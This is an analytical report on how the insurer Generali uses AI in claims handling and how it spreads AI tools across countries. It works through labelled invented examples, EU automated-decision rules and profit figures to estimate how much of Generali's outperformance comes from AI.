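The fraud check needs a person because most claims are honest. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and a model flags 80% of those and 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 160 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones. About three in four flagged customers would have done nothing wrong, so the insurer has to investigate before it refuses a claim.

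Insurers can also limit automation to small claims. Euresa's *Damage Recognition in Claims* describes a project, still in development, that uses AI to check the customer's documents and speed up the damage assessment. It targets standard, simple damage, particularly below a set value.

### The tools Generali has described

In Hong Kong, Generali uses an AI agent to read health claims. The agent turns claim forms, medical reports, invoices and receipts into structured data, according to an announcement of 26 February 2026 carried by Insurance-Canada.ca (2026). CoverGo, which supplies the agent, says it makes processing faster and more accurate.

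Generali Switzerland is developing KAssis, an assistant for its claims handlers. It finds information in documents and guidelines, flags inconsistencies and suggests settlements. Generali's *KAssis* reports "measurable gains in productivity" from a trial on 50 claims of varying complexity, but does not give the size of the gains. Fifty claims are too few to measure rare mistakes. If the assistant suggested a badly wrong settlement in 1 of every 100 claims on average, a trial of that size would include no such mistake about 60% of the time.

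Injury claims are harder to automate because the insurer and the injured person often negotiate. Generali can use a predictive model to propose a payout, according to an undated case study by AWS, the Amazon cloud business that supplies Generali's data and AI platform. If such a model is trained on past settlements, its proposals will reflect what people accepted, which may be less than they were owed.

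AWS also reports that Generali now settles claims in one day instead of several, and simple health claims in seconds. The clearest example of settlement in seconds is in Austria.

### Austrian health claims

On 13 November 2025, Sesana said that Generali had automated 56% of its health invoice processing in Austria and was settling pharmacy invoices in 18 seconds, according to Generali's transcript. The 56% figure is now a year old, and the rate may well have risen.

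The pharmacy system is older than Lifetime Partner 27. Qorus' *Gone In 18 Seconds* (2024), an award entry from Generali Austria, already reported the same settlement time. Customers scan a QR code at the pharmacy with Generali's app instead of filling in a form or uploading an invoice. Ordinary software can read a QR code, so these claims may need much less AI than claims made with a photographed doctor's bill. As with Deep Property, savings from before the plan should not count towards the AI benefit.

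Sesana did not define the 56%. The simplest reading is that 56 of every 100 invoices are processed without staff handling them, and those are probably the easier ones. Suppose they average €25 and used to take staff 3 minutes each, while the other 44 average €300 and take 20 minutes each.

| Invented example, 100 invoices | Number | Staff time before automation | Money claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
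| Automated | 56 | 168 minutes | €1,400 |
| Still handled by staff | 44 | 880 minutes | €13,200 |
| Automated share | 56% | 16% | 10% |

In this example, automating more than half of the invoices saves only about a sixth of the work. The real mix of invoices in Austria could make the saving larger or smaller.

Sesana also gave no error rate, number of appeals or share of invoices refused. An insurer could reach 56% by approving every small invoice without checking it. That might be sensible if the checks cost more than the mistakes, but it would not show that the software can judge a claim. The 18-second figure measures how long the customer waits, and it applies only to pharmacy invoices.

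Austria's public health insurers keep staff more involved. Their software reads doctors' invoices, and employees check and confirm the results. Cloudflight, which helped build the system, reports in *Automated reimbursement with the help of AI* that it saves 90% of the time spent on data entry per case and lets the same staff handle 8% more submissions a year. If the 8% is the full gain in capacity, data entry previously took less than a tenth of their time. Generali's savings likewise depend on how much of the whole job its software replaces.

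### The 40% productivity gain

Slide 19 of Generali's 2025 results presentation showed a much larger figure, a long-run productivity gain of 40% in claims management. On the analyst call of 12 March 2026, Farquhar Murray of Autonomous Research asked how far away that gain was and what might delay it.

Sesana replied that it would take much less than ten years, according to Generali's transcript. He thought significant gains might appear in the company's disclosures in three to five years, between 2029 and 2031, but did not promise the full 40% by then. Since he expected most of the benefit to come after the current plan, the €350 million ambition probably includes only a small part of the 40%.

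The most advanced project uses AI agents for material damage, which is damage to property such as cars and buildings. These claims are a natural place to start because they are numerous and come with similar photos and repair bills. An agent could take the parked-car claim from the first photos to a proposed amount, then pass it to a handler for approval. Generali was running a couple of pilots in Eastern Europe and a couple in Spain and Portugal. Sesana said they were developing nicely but gave no results. He saw no real bottleneck, but expected that turning tools built for one country into a common one would take time.

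He also said staff would have to get used to varying results. Human handlers already differ from one another, and he expected AI to vary in a different way. Andrea Pietrasanta, Generali's head of data, AI and automation, told AWS that an automated service becomes more consistent and less prone to error. Both can be right, because fixed rules give the same answer every time, while a generative model may value the same dent differently on two attempts. Generali could measure that variation by running the same claim through an agent many times.

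Neither Murray nor Sesana defined the 40% in their exchange. It could mean that each employee handles 40% more claims, in which case the same number of claims takes 29% fewer hours (1 − 1/1.4). A considerably more ambitious reading is that each claim takes 40% fewer hours, which would let each employee handle 67% more claims.

Sesana will leave Generali at the end of the year, before it is clear whether his forecast was right. The board reorganised top management in October 2026, and his post of general manager will disappear, according to il Giornale's *Generali, via Sesana più poteri a Terzariol* (2026). Terzariol will take over his duties, including the supervision of operations.

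### Cheaper handling and more accurate payment

AI can raise an insurer's profit from claims by making them cheaper to handle and by bringing payments closer to what the insurer owes.

AWS reports in its case study that Generali saved more than €200 million in operating costs during the first three years of its flagship AI tools. It separately reports that Generali became more accurate in judging whether a claim was eligible and how much to pay, but gives no amount for that gain. The €200 million appears to be a three-year total of savings in operating costs, so it is a different measure from the €200 million run-rate that Generali announced in November 2026.

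The second gain could easily be the larger. Suppose an insurer pays €1 billion in claims a year and spends €50 million handling them, all on staff time.

| Invented example, € million a year | Handling costs | Claims paid | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 1,000 | 1,050 | – |
| Handling costs fall by 10% | 45 | 1,000 | 1,045 | 5 |
| Each employee handles 40% more claims | 36 | 1,000 | 1,036 | 14 |
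| Staff hours fall by 40% | 30 | 1,000 | 1,030 | 20 |
| Claims paid fall by 1% | 50 | 990 | 1,040 | 10 |
| Staff hours fall by 40%, but claims paid rise by 2% | 30 | 1,020 | 1,050 | 0 |

A 1% fall in claims paid saves twice as much as a 10% cut in handling costs. The last row shows the risk of focusing on speed. If faster approval adds 2% to claims paid, it wipes out the savings from a 40% cut in staff hours.

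If claims take the same 64% of revenue as in the earlier motor example, they cost Generali about €24 billion of its roughly €37 billion in annual P&C revenue. One per cent of that €24 billion is about €240 million, roughly the AI benefit that the whole group expects to have in place by the end of 2026.

Generali could save part of that 1% without treating any customer worse. In the parked-car claim, for example, the handler might forget to pursue the van's insurer, which would cost Generali €2,100. Software that reads every accident report for signs of another driver's fault could prevent that.

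But more accurate payment should sometimes mean paying more. Suppose the insurer in the table overpays some customers by €30 million a year and underpays others by €10 million. Correcting all the mistakes would save it €20 million, while correcting only the overpayments would save €30 million. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to build tools that look only for overpayments. Allianz, for example, promotes its Insurance Copilot partly as a way to avoid unnecessary payouts. The tool compares invoices with descriptions of the incident and highlights discrepancies.

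Generali could test for this by having experienced handlers reassess a random sample of closed claims without seeing the original decision. If they found as many underpayments as before and fewer overpayments, the software would be saving money without making payments fairer.

### Wrong refusals and human review

The Geneva Association, an international insurance industry body, has asked whether AI will strengthen customers' trust or "quietly" erode it. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists claims among the areas concerned.

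Wrong refusals are probably the most direct way for an insurer to lose that trust, and small ones are easy to miss. Suppose a system handles 100,000 invoices and wrongly refuses 1% of them, worth €25 each. If customers appeal against only 5% of those 1,000 refusals, the insurer learns of only 50 and might conclude that the system is nearly perfect. It would also keep almost €24,000 that it owed, and it could count that money as part of its AI benefit.

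A human handler can make the same mistake, but a faulty rule repeats it on every similar claim until someone notices. However, the insurer can correct the rule once and find all the customers it affected, which is much harder when dozens of handlers have each made their own mistakes.

One safeguard is to let software approve claims but send every proposed refusal to a person. This need not add much work. If the Austrian system handles 56 of every 100 invoices and would refuse 5% of those, staff would review about three more, and automation would fall from 56% to about 53%. Sesana did not say whether the system works this way.

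#### The limits in GDPR Article 22

Besides the AI rules described under pricing, EU data protection law restricts automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal to pay an insurance claim could well have such an effect.

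The right has three exceptions. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A contract alone is not enough for health claims, because a company may use health data in these decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

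Generali's Austrian company listed only changes of address and bank account under fully automated processes in its February 2025 privacy notices (Generali Versicherung, 2025). It also told customers that they could have an employee review a fully automated decision.

In its December 2025 notice, Generali Versicherung (2025) goes much further and tells customers that it now makes some decisions on insurance applications and claims solely by automated processing, including decisions with legal effects. It argues that it has to make many urgent decisions, and that without automation customers would face unreasonable delays or higher premiums. Generali was automating claims before it adopted this wording, since the 18-second pharmacy settlements were running by 2024.

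Human review of this kind begins only when the customer asks. Someone who has lost €25 may not bother to ask, or may not know that software made the decision. Reviewing a random sample of refused claims would find some of the mistakes that customers don't report.

Article 22 covers decisions made solely by automated means, so a tool like KAssis, which leaves the decision to a handler, would normally fall outside it. But in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to offer a contract. A handler who accepts nearly every settlement the software suggests might raise the same problem. Generali could check for this by recording how often handlers change the suggested amount, and whether they change it more often when the suggestion is wrong.

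## How does Generali spread an AI tool from one country to the group?

Most of the claims tools that Generali has described each work in a single country. KAssis is in Switzerland, the 18-second pharmacy settlements are in Austria, and the agent that reads health claims is in Hong Kong. Each would be worth far more if Generali could use it in other countries, because copying software costs little compared with building it.

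Adapting a copied tool to another country still costs money, since every country has its own policies, language, laws and computer systems. Suppose a tool for reading repair bills costs €6 million, of which €5 million pays for parts that would work anywhere and €1 million pays for fitting the tool to one country. Ten countries would spend €60 million if each built its own, but €15 million if they shared the common parts.

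The next table shows how long a country would take to recover its own costs.

| Invented example | Yearly saving | Builds its own tool for €6 million | Adapts a shared tool for €1 million | Adapts a shared tool for €3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large country | €4 million | 18 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| Medium-sized country | €1.5 million | 4 years | 8 months | 2 years |
| Small country | €0.2 million | 30 years | 5 years | 15 years |

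The small country would never build this tool itself, and it might turn down even the shared one if old computer systems made it cost €3 million to adapt. Its refusal would hardly affect the group's profit. In a group with two large countries, three medium-sized ones and five small ones, the tool saves €13.5 million a year, with €8 million of that in the two large countries and €1 million in the five small ones combined.

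### What has to change in each country

Motor claims, for example, work differently in Italy and Germany. In Italy, a driver who was not at fault in a collision normally claims from their own insurer, which then settles with the other driver's insurer. In Germany, the driver normally claims directly from the other driver's insurer. A claims tool built for Italy would therefore need a different sequence of steps in Germany, as well as German documents and policy terms.

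Language models have made the documents easier to deal with, for example through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a claims handler asks whether a policy covers hail damage, the software searches that country's documents for the relevant clauses and passes them to the model along with the question. The model does not change, so a group could use the same one everywhere and give each country its own set of documents. The main alternative, fine-tuning, retrains the model on the company's data and costs more. When EIOPA surveyed insurers on generative AI, 38% used RAG, 21% used fine-tuning and 27% used neither, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

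An assistant like KAssis, which looks things up in documents and guidelines, should be fairly easy to move to another country this way. Each country would still have to test its answers.

Old computer systems are probably a bigger obstacle. An insurer's core system stores its policies, calculates premiums and records claims, and an AI tool has to read from it and write to it. If ten countries each have a different core system, installing 16 tools in all of them could take 160 connections, compared with 16 if they shared one system.

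### Generali Core Tech and "Insurance in a Box"

Generali's shared core system is "Insurance in a Box", which handles life and property and casualty policies. Generali Core Tech, the software unit launched in February 2026, will run and develop it. According to Generali's announcement, the unit's roughly 150 experts will work with local teams in each country and use the platform of the insurance software company RGI.

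By then "Insurance in a Box" was live in Spain and Switzerland, and Generali was extending it to Portugal, Hungary, Slovenia and Croatia. The project will initially cover about 15 million policies. Generali has 75 million customers, so this phase would reach at most a fifth of them. The list does not include Italy, Germany, France or Austria, where a shared system could support far more business but would also be harder to introduce.

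Moving a country to a new core system is a large project because the insurer has to transfer every policy correctly, including life policies that may be decades old. Generali can connect AI tools to the old systems in the meantime, but it may have to redo some of those connections later. An error in one update to a shared system could also affect every country that uses it.

David Cis, the chief operating officer, expects Core Tech's use of generative AI to change software development "radically". If he is right, adapting a tool to another country should get cheaper, since much of that work is programming. In the invented example, the tool would be worth adapting for more of the small countries if the work cost €1 million instead of €3 million.

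### Central staff and shared services

Generali's local companies get help introducing these tools. According to Generali's transcript of the March 2026 analyst call, Donnet said that expert teams were carrying out the plan's main initiatives across countries with "hands-on guidance from head office".

Generali had 300 AI and data specialists at the start of the plan, about one for every 290 employees, and they are responsible for delivering its flagship AI applications. That may be enough people to build and maintain common tools, but local staff will have to do much of the work of introducing the tools.

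Generali also wants to move more of its ordinary work into shared services, which are central teams that work for several countries. At the start of the plan, these teams had 2.5% of the group's full-time-equivalent staff. Generali aims to raise that share to 9% in the long term, but does not expect to reach it by 2027. In a group of about 88,000 employees, that would mean an increase from roughly 2,200 people to 7,900.

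The plan includes common IT systems, wider use of the group's existing procurement and security services, and central service platforms for standardised, labour-intensive work. In health insurance, Generali plans a services "factory" that builds on Europ Assistance, its travel and assistance business, and centralises expertise in claims management.

Centralising this work makes it easier to automate, because a single team with one procedure needs only one version of the tool. If 12 local offices each check invoices in their own way, Generali has to either agree on one procedure first or build 12 versions.

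But standardised manual work is also the work AI is most likely to take over. Suppose Generali moves the work of 5,000 people into shared services and then automates half of it. The central teams would grow by only 2,500 people, even though the move fully succeeded. Progress towards 9% is therefore a poor measure of how well Generali is spreading its AI tools.

### MIT and outside suppliers

Generali began its research collaboration with MIT in 2024. In March 2026, Donnet said that three "high-impact use cases" were close to delivery and that new lines of research would start that year. He did not name the three, so it is unclear whether they concern underwriting or claims. The November release described MIT as a strategic partner, but the passages Radiocor quoted do not mention finished tools.

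Sesana told analysts in March that Generali was experimenting with several AI providers, but did not name them. At least two of its suppliers, AWS and CoverGo, are known from other sources.

Using several providers gives Generali more bargaining power and lets it switch when a better model comes out, but it also requires more testing. With three models and ten countries, for example, a careful insurer would have to test 30 combinations each time it changed the tool.

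AXA has a central AI hub that is "vendor-agnostic", meaning it is not tied to one supplier. Rosanes (2026), in *AXA scales governed AI infrastructure across global operations*, reported in September that five AXA companies were already using it. One of them, AXA XL, was building applications for claims and email. Such a hub can keep security checks and records in one place while each company builds the tools it needs.

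### Tools for sales agents

Generali also wants AI to help the people who sell its policies. In its January 2025 plan, it promised them AI tools for assessment, sales and administration, and better systems for managing customer relationships. Sesana said in March 2026 that the aim was to cut back-office work so that sales agents could spend more time with clients. He expects customers to choose how they deal with Generali, and agents to stay involved alongside the company and its customer centre.

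Suppose a sales agent works 40 hours a week, 15 of them on administration. Software that saves 5 of those hours raises the time available for clients from 25 hours to 30, a 20% increase. But if the agent is independent, the saved time does not lower Generali's wage bill. Generali gains only if the agent sells more, keeps more customers or accepts a lower commission.

These tools may therefore add little to the current AI benefit, since the €350 million ambition probably leaves out most revenue growth. Their value may appear first in other parts of the plan. For example, Generali wants 24 million customers to have more than one type of product with it by 2027, up from 20 million in 2024, and sales agents with more time could help it reach that goal.

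Generali can require its employees to use a new tool, but it may have to persuade independent sales agents. Anagina, an association of Generali agents in Italy, represents more than 12,000 agents and their staff, who handle about €4.5 billion of premiums a year. Its president, Davide Nicolao, called technology a useful support at the association's September 2026 meeting but said that the relationship with the customer was indispensable, Radiocor reported. He also listed AI's effect on how insurance is sold among the industry's most urgent challenges. His remarks suggest that agents would accept tools that do paperwork more readily than tools that deal with customers in their place.

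### What slows the spread

Scaling takes time partly because, as Sesana explained in March, Generali builds its AI agents for property damage claims for a specific country. It also runs more than one experiment at a time. This should show sooner which designs work, but it could leave Generali with several good tools for the same job, and head office would then have to choose one or combine them.

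Few insurers have gone through this process with AI agents, so Generali has little experience from other companies to draw on. Only 84 of the 957 use cases in EIOPA's survey involved agents, and most of those were at an early stage, according to DLA Piper.

Staff also have to learn the new tools. Sesana said the transformation includes change management, which means helping people adopt new ways of working. Generali's upskilling index was 61% in September 2026, against the plan's target of at least 90%. The index covers more than AI, so it does not measure how many claims handlers or underwriters can use a particular tool well.

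Rapid progress in AI is another difficulty. On the March call, James Shuck of Citigroup suggested that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, might arrive by about 2030. Sesana replied that he wasn't sure what would happen by then, because there was news every month. He wanted Generali to apply the technology it already had and be ready to do more. But a tool that takes three years to reach every country could be out of date before it gets to the last one. Generali can reduce this risk by keeping the model separate from the local rules and connections, so that it can replace the model without rebuilding the rest.

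From 1 January 2027, Generali will also group its insurance markets into five areas, all reporting to Terzariol, Radiocor reported in October. It aims to coordinate regions more closely and gain economies of scale while still responding to local opportunities.

Two of the new areas will include all six countries on the list for "Insurance in a Box" and all the places where Generali was testing AI agents for property damage. One will group Spain, Portugal and Switzerland with France, Greece and Latin America, and the other will group Austria with Central and Eastern Europe. Each regional head could try a tool in one market and then require it in the others.

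Sesana's departure at the end of 2026 could still slow the work, since he was closely involved in it. Terzariol will lead preparation of the next strategic plan, which starts in about January 2027, according to il Giornale's *Generali, più vicina l'intesa con Orcel* (2026). Terzariol will have to decide how quickly to extend the claims agents.

### How many countries use each tool?

In November 2026, Generali said it was centralising skills and platforms to reduce fragmentation between countries. The reports by Radiocor and Teleborsa do not give the number of countries for any of the 16 priority use cases. The most recent details on individual systems are from before then.

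| System | Where Generali was using it | Date of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Group Geospatial Platform | Italy, France, Spain and Global Corporate & Commercial | November 2025 |
| Storm model | Italy, France and the Czech Republic | November 2025 |
| Automated health invoices | Austria | November 2025 |
| "Insurance in a Box" (the shared core system) | Spain and Switzerland, with four more countries under way | February 2026 |
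| AI agent for health claims | Hong Kong | February 2026 |
| AI agents for property damage claims | Pilots in Eastern Europe, Spain and Portugal | March 2026 |

None of these systems was live in more than three named countries at the time. Some have probably spread since, and Generali may have others it has not described publicly.

Generali expects its AI investments in Germany to add about €100 million a year to the operating result there from 2027, Radiocor reported in October 2026. If that amount is part of the group's March ambition of more than €350 million, Germany would account for up to 29% of it.

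Generali is reorganising its German business at the same time. It plans to cut the workforce by about 9%, mainly through voluntary retirement, and bring scattered teams together in Munich, Cologne, Karlsruhe, Hamburg and Saarbrücken. Radiocor did not attribute the job cuts to AI. It also did not break down the €100 million by tool, so some of the gain could come from tools built for Germany alone.

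The number of countries where a tool is live is only a rough guide to how much the group uses it, because a tool in eight small countries may handle fewer claims than one used only in Italy. For each use case, Generali could instead publish the share of the group's eligible claims or policies that the tool handles, and update it every year.

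## How much of Generali's expected outperformance comes from AI?

AI probably accounts for only a small part of Generali's expected outperformance. The company's earnings per share are growing much faster than planned, but the AI benefit is too small to explain most of the gap.

The table compares the plan's targets with Generali's outlook, which Morningstar and Teleborsa reported on 18 November 2026. Where Generali gave no outlook, the table uses the latest figure.

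| Measure | Target in Lifetime Partner 27 | Outlook or latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted earnings per share | 8–10% growth a year, 2024–2027 | Above 14% a year, 2024–2026 |
| Net holding cash flow | Above €11 billion in total, 2025–2027 | Above €7.6 billion by the end of 2026 |
| Dividend per share | Above 10% growth a year | On track for above 10% |
| Share buybacks | At least €1.5 billion | €1 billion completed |
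| P&C GEX ratio | About 1.5 points lower by 2027 | About 0.5 points lower in 2025 |
| Upskilling index | At least 90% | 61% at the end of September 2026 |

Generali is furthest ahead of target on earnings per share. After two years of 14% growth, it would need only 2.4% in 2027 to reach the top of its target range, and it would stay within the range if earnings per share fell by 3%. It could therefore meet this target even if its AI tools added nothing more in 2027.

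Net holding cash flow is mainly the dividends that Generali's subsidiaries pay to the parent company, less the parent's own costs. Generali needs another €3.4 billion in 2027, after €7.6 billion in the first two years, an average of €3.8 billion a year. Subsidiaries usually pay dividends out of the previous year's profit, so most of what AI saves in 2026 would not reach the parent until 2027, and the €7.6 billion probably includes very little of those savings.

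The dividend depends on both profit and a board decision. Slides on capital management from Generali (2025) give a 2024 baseline of €1.28 per share, apparently for this target. Growth of 10% a year would raise the dividend to about €1.70 in 2027.

### The AI benefit next to the group's profit

The €200 million AI benefit is 2.5% of the 2025 operating result of €8.0 billion. Generali reports that this result was 9.7% higher than the year before, so the 2024 result was about €7.3 billion. If the result for all of 2026 grows by 8.5%, as it did in the first nine months, it will reach about €8.7 billion. The increase over two years would be about €1.4 billion, and €200 million is about 14% of that.

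Subtracting €200 million from the 2026 result would not show what Generali would have earned without AI. The figure is a run-rate, so the 2026 accounts may include only €100–150 million of it. Generali may also have measured it against forecast costs, and may have passed part of the gain on to customers because of competition.

The table gives a rough estimate of how much AI could have added to earnings per share. Generali's adjusted net profit was €3.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Radiocor, or about €4.9 billion annualized. The estimate assumes that tax and outside shareholders in the subsidiaries take 30% of any AI gain.

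| AI gain in the 2026 accounts | Share of adjusted net profit | Yearly growth in earnings per share without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.0% |
| €100 million | 1.4% | 13.2% |
| €150 million | 2.1% | 12.8% |
| €200 million | 2.9% | 12.4% |

Growth would exceed the 10% upper limit in every row. To explain the whole gap between 10% and 14%, AI would have to add about €480 million to the 2026 operating result. Even if all €200 million were in the accounts, it would explain about 40% of the gap.

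The true share is probably even lower. Donnet said in March 2026 that the original plan already included around €300 million of efficiency gains from AI. The earnings target presumably assumed those gains, so only AI savings above that amount can help Generali beat the target.

He did not say how much of the €300 million Generali had expected by the end of 2026. If the gains had been planned to build up evenly over three years, they would have reached €200 million by then, nearly the same as the current forecast. But he said work was ahead of the original assumptions, so Generali may have expected most of the gains in 2027. If AI adds €50 million more to the 2026 accounts than planned, it explains about a tenth of the gap.

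### Where the growth in profit came from

Generali's operating result rose by about €505 million in the first nine months of 2026. Radiocor reported the results of each business, and most of the increases below are calculated from the growth rates.

| Business | Operating result, first nine months of 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Life | €3.3 billion | About +€230 million |
| P&C insurance | €2 billion | Stable |
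| P&C investments | €853 million | +€117 million |
| Asset management | €482 million | About +€53 million |
| Banca Generali | €557 million | About +€143 million |
| Holding company | –€425 million | –€26 million |
| Group | €6.45 billion | About +€505 million |

The rows do not add up exactly because of rounding and adjustments between the businesses.

Selling and servicing P&C insurance, which Donnet has linked most directly to AI, contributed almost nothing to the increase. Banca Generali, the group's private bank, added more than the whole P&C business. Teleborsa reports that the bank benefits from absorbing the brokerage Intermonte, and Generali has also finished integrating the asset manager Conning. AI may have lowered costs in these businesses too, but Generali has not published a figure for the savings in any of them.

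Life insurance made the largest contribution. Between the start of 2025 and September 2026, customers paid in €25.2 billion more than they took out. Generali can keep earning fees and margins on this money for years. If it makes 0.5% a year, for example, that adds about €126 million a year to profit.

AI may have helped P&C insurance even though profit there was stable, because unusually costly storms and other disasters could have offset the gain. Borean said the impact of natural catastrophes and man-made events was the largest Generali had ever recorded in the first nine months of a year, Radiocor reported. The cost was €800 million between July and September alone, four times the AI benefit for a full year. Morningstar put the nine-month total at more than €1 billion.

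Without these losses, the combined ratio might have improved. The €1 billion is at least 3.6% of P&C revenue for the nine months. Generali budgeted 2.8% for catastrophes in 2025, and actual losses in the first nine months of that year were well below that. Disasters therefore seem to have added at least 0.8 percentage points to the ratio, yet it rose by only 0.5. The 0.3-point difference, worth about €80 million, could reflect cheaper claims handling, higher prices or other things. The estimate is rough, partly because the €1 billion includes man-made events and the budget does not.

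#### A strong 2025 for P&C

Generali's P&C operating result grew by 4.5% in the first nine months of 2026. If full-year growth is the same, the result must have risen by about 20% in 2025 to reach the 12% average annual growth Generali expects.

This timing does not fit AI well, and the weather and motor prices fit it better. The run-rate has presumably been growing since the plan began, so AI should have added more in 2026 than in 2025.

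| Period | Operating result | P&C combined ratio |
|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 2025 | €5.9 billion (+10.1%) | 92.3% (1.7 points better) |
| All of 2025 | €8.0 billion (+9.7%) | 92.6% (1.4 points better) |
| First quarter of 2026 | – | 90.5% (0.8 points worse) |
| First nine months of 2026 | €6.45 billion (+8.5%) | 92.8% (0.5 points worse) |

The nine-month 2025 figures are from Generali's *Investors* page. The first-quarter 2026 ratio is from Insurer Brain's *Generali/2026/Q1 earnings press release* (2026), a third-party summary that also mentions the effect of natural catastrophes. The ratio was already worsening before the costly summer.

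Motor prices could have had a much larger effect than AI. Motor brings in roughly €12 billion a year, so the 7% rise in average premiums in 2025 adds €840 million, or about €700 million after commissions of 16%, as in the earlier motor example. If claims take up 64% of revenue, the 1% rise in their expected cost offsets about €80 million of that gain.

That leaves around €600 million a year, three times the AI benefit. The actual gain was probably smaller, because some customers left and running costs rose. It also arrived gradually, since customers pay the new price only when their policies renew. Part of the 2025 increase would therefore have helped the 2026 results. Better pricing models may have helped Generali decide which premiums to raise, so the two gains could overlap.

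#### The effect of share buybacks

Buybacks raise earnings per share without raising profit. A company that earns €100 and has 100 shares earns €1 per share. If it buys back and cancels two shares, it earns about €1.02 per share.

Generali has bought back €1 billion of its shares under the plan. It has roughly 1.5 billion shares, so at an average price of €35 it would have bought about 29 million, or 1.9%. This would add nearly one percentage point a year to growth in earnings per share over two years, or a little less if Generali would otherwise have earned interest on the money. A €100–150 million gain from AI would add about as much. Like AI, the buybacks were part of the plan from the start, so they help explain the growth more than the outperformance.

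Some of the growth in net profit also came from outside the operating result. Adjusted net profit rose 12% in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 8.5% for the operating result. In the first half, before the summer's disasters, adjusted net profit had risen 13.7%, according to LaPresse's *Generali, utile netto primo semestre sale a 2,54 miliardi (+13,7%)* (2026). The AI benefit is part of the operating result, so it cannot explain why net profit grew faster than the operating result.

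### Looking for AI in running costs

AI's effect is easier to see in the GEX ratio than in total profit, because storms and financial markets have little direct effect on P&C running costs. Generali's ratio fell by about 0.5 points in 2025, which is on pace for the planned 1.5-point reduction over three years. At current revenue, a 0.5-point reduction saves about €185 million a year.

The amount is close to the €200 million AI benefit, but the two are not the same saving. The ratio had fallen by the end of 2025, while the €200 million includes tools Generali introduced in 2026.

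The ratio compares costs with revenue, so it can fall even when costs rise. The table starts from the earlier motor example and uses revenue growth of 6.6%. Generali expects its P&C premiums to have grown at that yearly rate in the first two years of the plan.

| Invented example | Revenue | Running costs | GEX ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | €500,000 | €65,000 | 13.0% |
| Revenue is flat and costs fall by 3.8% | €500,000 | €62,500 | 12.5% |
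| Revenue grows by 6.6% and costs rise by 2.5% | €533,000 | €66,625 | 12.5% |
| Revenue grows by 6.6% and costs stay the same | €533,000 | €65,000 | 12.2% |

An insurer that raises its prices quickly can therefore cut the ratio by half a point while spending more on staff and computers. Limiting cost growth to 2.5% in a growing business may still require productivity gains, and AI could contribute to them. But we can't tell from the ratio alone how much of a fall comes from AI and how much from higher motor premiums.

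Acquisition costs, which include commissions, also rose in 2025, and the GEX ratio excludes commissions. If running costs fall by 0.5 points of revenue and commissions rise by 0.3, the insurer saves only 0.2 points. One possible reason for the increase is that Generali is growing mainly in non-motor insurance, where commissions tend to be higher. Another, which would be more of a concern for the AI figures, is that sales agents took over work from employees for higher commissions. The GEX ratio would then improve even though the work had only moved.

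The Radiocor and Morningstar reports on the first nine months of 2026 do not give the GEX ratio. If the ratio fell by at least another 0.5 points in 2026, Generali would stay on pace for its target. The fall would be better evidence of AI's effect if running costs also grew more slowly than wages and the number of policies.

### How saved hours become profit

An insurer's gain from saved staff time depends on how it uses the hours. The next table shows this for a claims department with 100 handlers who each cost €60,000 a year. A new tool saves 10% of their time, worth €600,000 a year.

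| What the insurer does | Effect on yearly profit | Timing or one-off cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does not replace the next 10 people who leave | +€600,000 | Two years, if five leave each year |
| Pays 10 people to leave | +€600,000 | €900,000 if each receives 18 months' pay |
| Handles 11% more claims with the same staff | Avoids hiring 11 people, at €660,000 | Only once the business has grown that much |
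| Has handlers check difficult claims more carefully | Depends on the change in claims paid | May take years to measure |
| Changes nothing else | None | – |

The first two choices lower the wage bill. The third leaves the wage bill unchanged, and the gain comes from serving more customers. The fourth could be worth the most, since small changes in claims payments can outweigh large savings in handling costs. An insurer could report a productivity gain of 10% in any of the five cases.

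If all of Generali's €200 million came from employing fewer people, at an assumed cost of €70,000 each, that would be about 2,900 jobs, or 3% of the workforce. Generali's headcount does not show such a fall. An undated page for investors lists around 87,000 employees, compared with the more usual figure of about 88,000. Neither number is precise enough to establish a trend, and acquisitions can hide job cuts elsewhere.

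Headcount could also stay level while AI saves a lot of work. Premiums grew by 3.6% in 2025 and by 4.5% in the first nine months of 2026. Part of that growth came from higher prices, which don't create extra claims, but some of it presumably came from new business that would have needed more staff without AI.

The planned job cuts in Germany should eventually lower the wage bill there, whether or not AI makes them possible. Borean forecast restructuring charges for 2026 and 2027, and Generali had also expected charges in the last quarter of 2025, according to Quartr's third-party summary, *Assicurazioni Generali (G) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. The operating result excludes these charges, so it can make a job cut look profitable sooner than it is.

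Generali could show how much AI has saved by publishing the number of claims or policies per full-time employee in each country, along with its severance costs and payments to outside contractors. The contractor payments matter because an insurer can reduce its headcount by outsourcing the same work.

### Analysts and the share price

Analysts disagree widely about what Generali is worth. The three banks below have price targets, or estimates of where a share should trade in the future, ranging from €38 to €73.

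| Bank | Rating | Price target | Last change to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferies | Hold | €38 | Raised from €28.50 in September 2026 |
| JPMorgan | Neutral | €48 | Raised from €46 on 27 November 2026 |
| Berenberg | Buy | €73 | Raised from €71 in July 2026 |

Jefferies lowered its rating from Buy to Hold in the same September note, according to *ANALYSE-FLASH* (2026), a bulletin from the German news agency dpa-AFX. Jefferies still had the Hold rating and the €38 target shortly before the investor day, according to *JEFFERIES stuft GENERALI SPA auf 'Hold'*.

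Berenberg last raised its target after an update on the second quarter, according to dpa-AFX's *BERENBERG stuft GENERALI SPA auf 'Buy'* (2026). A later notice with the same title reports that the bank left the target unchanged after the investor day. So the most optimistic of the three saw no reason to raise its valuation after hearing about AI in London, though it may already have expected what Generali announced.

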